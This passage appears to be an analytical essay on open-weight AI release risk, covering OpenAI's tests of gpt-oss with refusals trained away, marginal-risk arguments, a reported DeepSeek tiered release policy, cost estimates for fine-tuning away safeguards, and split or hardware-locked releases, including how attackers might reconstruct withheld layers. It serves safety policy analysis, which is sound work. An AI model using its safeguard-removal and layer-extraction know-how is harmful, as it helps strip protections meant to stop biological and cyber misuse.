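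SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The hacking version improved much less. OpenAI trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, and its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model never refused these tasks. Browsing helped in only 4% of attempts. The usual failures were general ones, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and giving up too early on a good approach.

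An attacker can also try again when the model fails. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an intruder on a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. This is good evidence about what an attacker could do with the methods OpenAI had in August 2025. But OpenAI says it may have missed some of the model's potential because its specialist training data was small, its tools were basic, and it did not try restoring the biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

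The margin in biology may also have been small. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in that field, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss matched o3, the model just below that level, on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI did not state how large a margin it wanted.

*Deep Ignorance* also helps explain why filtering had so little effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI removed some hazardous material but cut several other biology datasets only by about half, a much weaker measure than the near-complete removal in the study. gpt-oss then did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut.

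### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add anything to what attackers already had. Marginal risk is the difference a release makes:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk without it

On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability that was publicly available but would not advance it significantly.

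The argument for this reasoning is that withholding a useful model protects no one if people can download a similar one elsewhere, and only deprives hospitals and researchers of it. The comparison also probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI had fine-tuned its own model but not its rivals', which makes OpenAI's conclusion more cautious than it looks.

OpenAI points out a serious problem with using marginal risk alone, because a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear difference. Suppose the limit is 70 on some scale and the best open-weight model scores 50. If every new release may score up to 3 points higher than the last, the seventh can reach 71, even though each developer could truthfully report that its model added little. OpenAI therefore recommends also looking at absolute risk.

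By 2026, GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, was already public. A new open-weight model that only matched it would have almost no marginal risk in hacking, however dangerous GLM-5.3 is. Judging releases by marginal risk also rewards the least careful developer, whose releases weaken the standard for everyone else.

Test scores also leave out some factors that affect the risk of a release. OpenAI mentions how easy a model is to run and fine-tune, and how often it makes things up. If one model fits on a single graphics processor and another needs a rack of them, far more criminals could use the first, even if both have the same scores.

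### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek included both kinds of risk in a policy it published on December 3, 2026. ChinaTechNews reports that the 12-page document has been described as China's first frontier AI risk policy designed for open-weight releases. A day later it had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 观察者网, which worked from copies other people had saved. The article gives no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek is revising the policy or has dropped it.

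Under its AI risk management policy, DeepSeek approves the release of a model's weights separately from its use in a hosted service. This is because the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers don't come with the download, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Every model intended for open release must therefore be tested without those guardrails. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down the model.

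DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier in each of the four areas. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), these tiers don't depend on an overall benchmark ranking, so a model that is mediocre in general can still be in the top tier for one area.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
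| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, strict mitigation, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis documents a sufficient safety margin below the red lines; committee approval |

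*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account. For L2 models, DeepSeek gives priority to mitigations that still work after release, which in practice favours measures in the weights or the training data over filters. For each danger it identifies, DeepSeek records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. It records the cumulative contribution to account for many small steps adding up.

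If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing an ability from a finished model is hard because the removed knowledge tends to come back with a little fine-tuning. A developer that tried this would have to repeat its test attacks on the new version.

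### What the policy leaves to judgement

A model's tier depends on how it compares with other models, so it can change when they do. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 for hacking and the leading closed model scores 70. A new DeepSeek model that scores 60 is L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If another company then releases an open-weight model that scores 62, the DeepSeek model becomes L1 and needs only an ordinary assessment, though it is as dangerous as before. An L3 model can also drop to L2 while it awaits release, as closed models improve. Open-weight models generally trail closed ones by months, so the strictest tier may seldom apply.

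The policy's red lines are absolute. They come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and 观察者网 reports that they take into account where a model runs, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. But an L1 model doesn't need that analysis. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, without fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for a top-tier model. Outsiders would therefore have to trust that the margin is large enough. The model card, the document describing each release, would include a statement with a summary of the test results and the reasons for releasing the model.

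An internal committee at DeepSeek approves L2 and L3 releases. It has at least seven members from management and from teams such as safety, legal affairs and product, and it can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The policy also separates the staff who test a model from those who manage its release. 刘 doubts whether companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

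*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) describes the guardrail-free test as a second round of testing with the service's protections switched off, to approximate what outsiders get when they obtain the weights. None of these accounts mentions a requirement to fine-tune the model or to suppress refusals in its activations. Switching off the service's filters leaves refusal training in place, but an attacker who runs the model can remove that too.

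On the long-answer biology test, gpt-oss scored zero even with no filter around it, and it beat the expert baseline only after OpenAI had trained its refusals away. DeepSeek may use fine-tuning anyway when it measures what a model can do. If it doesn't, it could put a model in too low a tier simply because the model refuses well. Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro had the same gap.

### Who else asks for tests of altered models

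Among official rules, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes close to requiring what OpenAI did. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic misuser could, for example by fine-tuning it. Their safeguards should also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they release the model. A signatory must not go ahead if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, but each signatory defines what is acceptable. Meta, which had released the Llama models, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

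In the United States, NTIA's 2024 report on open weights recommended that the government monitor marginal risk but did not propose restrictions at that time. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test, so a developer could comply without trying to remove its own model's safeguards.

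Researchers recommend more testing than the law requires. Casper and colleagues consider tests that tamper with the model necessary for judging what people could do with it after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* make similar recommendations. 观察者网 reports that two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, have announced measures to reduce the ability of their advanced models to carry out cyberattacks. These measures need the same testing, because fine-tuning might restore the ability.

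### The price of removing a safeguard

OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million. Removing today's safeguards costs far less, which is one reason for developers to assume somebody will do it.

The longest fine-tuning attack that a filtered model has withstood, in *Deep Ignorance*, used about 300 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion weights. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the attack needed

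6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A graphics processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in under nine hours. At $3 an hour, that costs about $26. With a less efficient setup and a few failed attempts, getting past the strongest filtering result so far might cost about $200.

Computing also gets cheaper, so a safeguard has to cost more to remove today than it will need to in future. If B is the attacker's budget, d the factor by which costs fall each year, and T the number of years the safeguard has to last, removal must now cost at least

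B × dᵀ

Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year, and that better methods cut the computation needed to train a model to a given standard about threefold a year. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching that standard 4.2-fold a year. A developer might want to keep the cost of removing a model's safeguards above $10,000 for three years, perhaps to give governments time to prepare other defences.

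| Yearly fall in cost | Removal must cost today | Multiple of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (cheaper hardware only) | about $27,000 | 137 |
| 4.2-fold (hardware and methods) | about $740,000 | 3,700 |

All of these inputs are uncertain. The $200 could be too low, because the filtered model was still resisting when that attack ended, and breaking it may take a longer one. It could also be far too high, because Rosati and colleagues raised the same model's score with a few hundred practice questions, though these may have mainly taught it to do well on that test.

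The faster rate may not apply to fine-tuning, because it measures how quickly the compute needed to train an equally good model from scratch falls. An attacker who fine-tunes an existing model still has to process every token through the same number of weights, so better methods help only if they let the model relearn from less data. Some changes in method, such as switching to a higher learning rate, have suddenly reduced the data needed by a large amount.

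Nobody would pay more to remove a safeguard than it would cost to train an equivalent model from scratch. The DNA model Evo 2 cost an estimated $10 million to train. If costs fall 4.2-fold a year, training an equivalent would cost less than $100,000 after a little over three years and less than $10,000 after about five. If the savings came only from cheaper hardware, the cost would take almost fourteen years to fall to $100,000.

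Computing may also be a small part of an attacker's costs. Suitable training material and the skill to use it can be harder to get than computing power, though AI agents can do a growing share of the technical work. An attacker who can pay for a laboratory to make a biological weapon is unlikely to be deterred by another $10,000 in computing costs.

### Whether large models are harder to unlock

The $200 applies to a small model, and the models that worry governments are often a hundred times larger. If removal costs C₀ for a model with N₀ weights, a simple guess for a model with N weights is

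C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

If the attacker needs the same amount of text for a model of any size, k is 1, because the cost per token is proportional to the number of weights. Removing the safeguards would then cost $2,000 for a model with 70 billion weights and $20,000 for one with 700 billion. After three years, the $20,000 would fall to about $7,300 at the slower rate and $270 at the faster one.

Keeping removal above $10,000 for three years would require these values of k:

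| Model size (weights) | Costs fall 1.4-fold a year | Costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Because large models learn from fewer examples, k may be below 1, but the little evidence is mixed. In Glarou and Jaggi's results for models with document filtering, the attacker needed slightly less text for a model with 1 billion weights than for one with 113 million, which gives a k of about 0.9. When training had also suppressed the subject, the attacker needed five times as much text for the larger model, and k was about 1.8.

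A k of 1.8 would be just about enough for the largest models, even at the faster rate. But that figure comes from small models and medical text, and the attacker only had to match an ordinary model of the same size. Nobody knows whether the trend continues as models grow several hundredfold. A developer could find out more by applying one safeguard to models of different sizes and measuring how much effort it takes to remove it from each.

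### Releases that hold something back

A developer whose model fails these tests can still make a partial release, holding back something that an attacker needs, either temporarily or permanently.

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, for example from a hosted service to selected researchers and then to everyone. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans while it still controls the model. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. DeepSeek's separate approvals would let it run a model as a service first and decide on the weights later.

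Delaying the release of a model's weights only postpones the harm unless people use the time to prepare. For example, software companies could repair the flaws that the model can find, so that the weights do less damage when they come out. Giving the weights to selected people first is risky. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online.

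A split model keeps some layers on the developer's server. For example, a developer might publish 30 of a model's 32 layers. A hospital could run those itself but would have to send activations to the server and back for every token. An attacker would have to do the same, so the developer can again require accounts, limit usage and keep logs, and can effectively recall the model by switching off the server. But a 500-token answer needs 500 round trips, which take 25 seconds if each lasts 50 milliseconds. The activations may also reveal what is in a patient's record, which undermines the hospital's reason for using its own machines.

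Splitting doesn't protect refusals, because an attacker can still suppress them in the layers that run at home. The missing layers may not stay secret either, since every request shows the attacker what goes into them and what comes out. If the missing part were a single matrix with 4,000 columns, then 4,000 suitable pairs of inputs and outputs would be enough to calculate it exactly:

W = Y X⁻¹

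Here the columns of X are the inputs and the columns of Y are the outputs. Real layers are more complicated, so the attacker would have to train a substitute to imitate them. That takes many more requests, which the developer could notice. Holding back more layers makes imitation harder but leaves less of the model for the hospital to run.

With a hardware lock, the hospital gets the whole model, encrypted. A protected area of the processor computes a fingerprint of the program that is about to run the model, signs it, and sends it to the developer. The developer supplies the key only if the program is approved, and the weights are decrypted only inside the protected area. An approved program can include a filter that the operator can't delete. The patient records never leave the building, which avoids the main drawback of a split model.

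The hospital can fine-tune a locked model only if the approved program allows it, and independent researchers can't examine the weights freely. In that sense the model is no longer open-weight. The lock also has to withstand people who own the machine and can take it apart, or who find a flaw in the processor's protection. One successful attempt would produce an unlocked copy that the developer couldn't recall.
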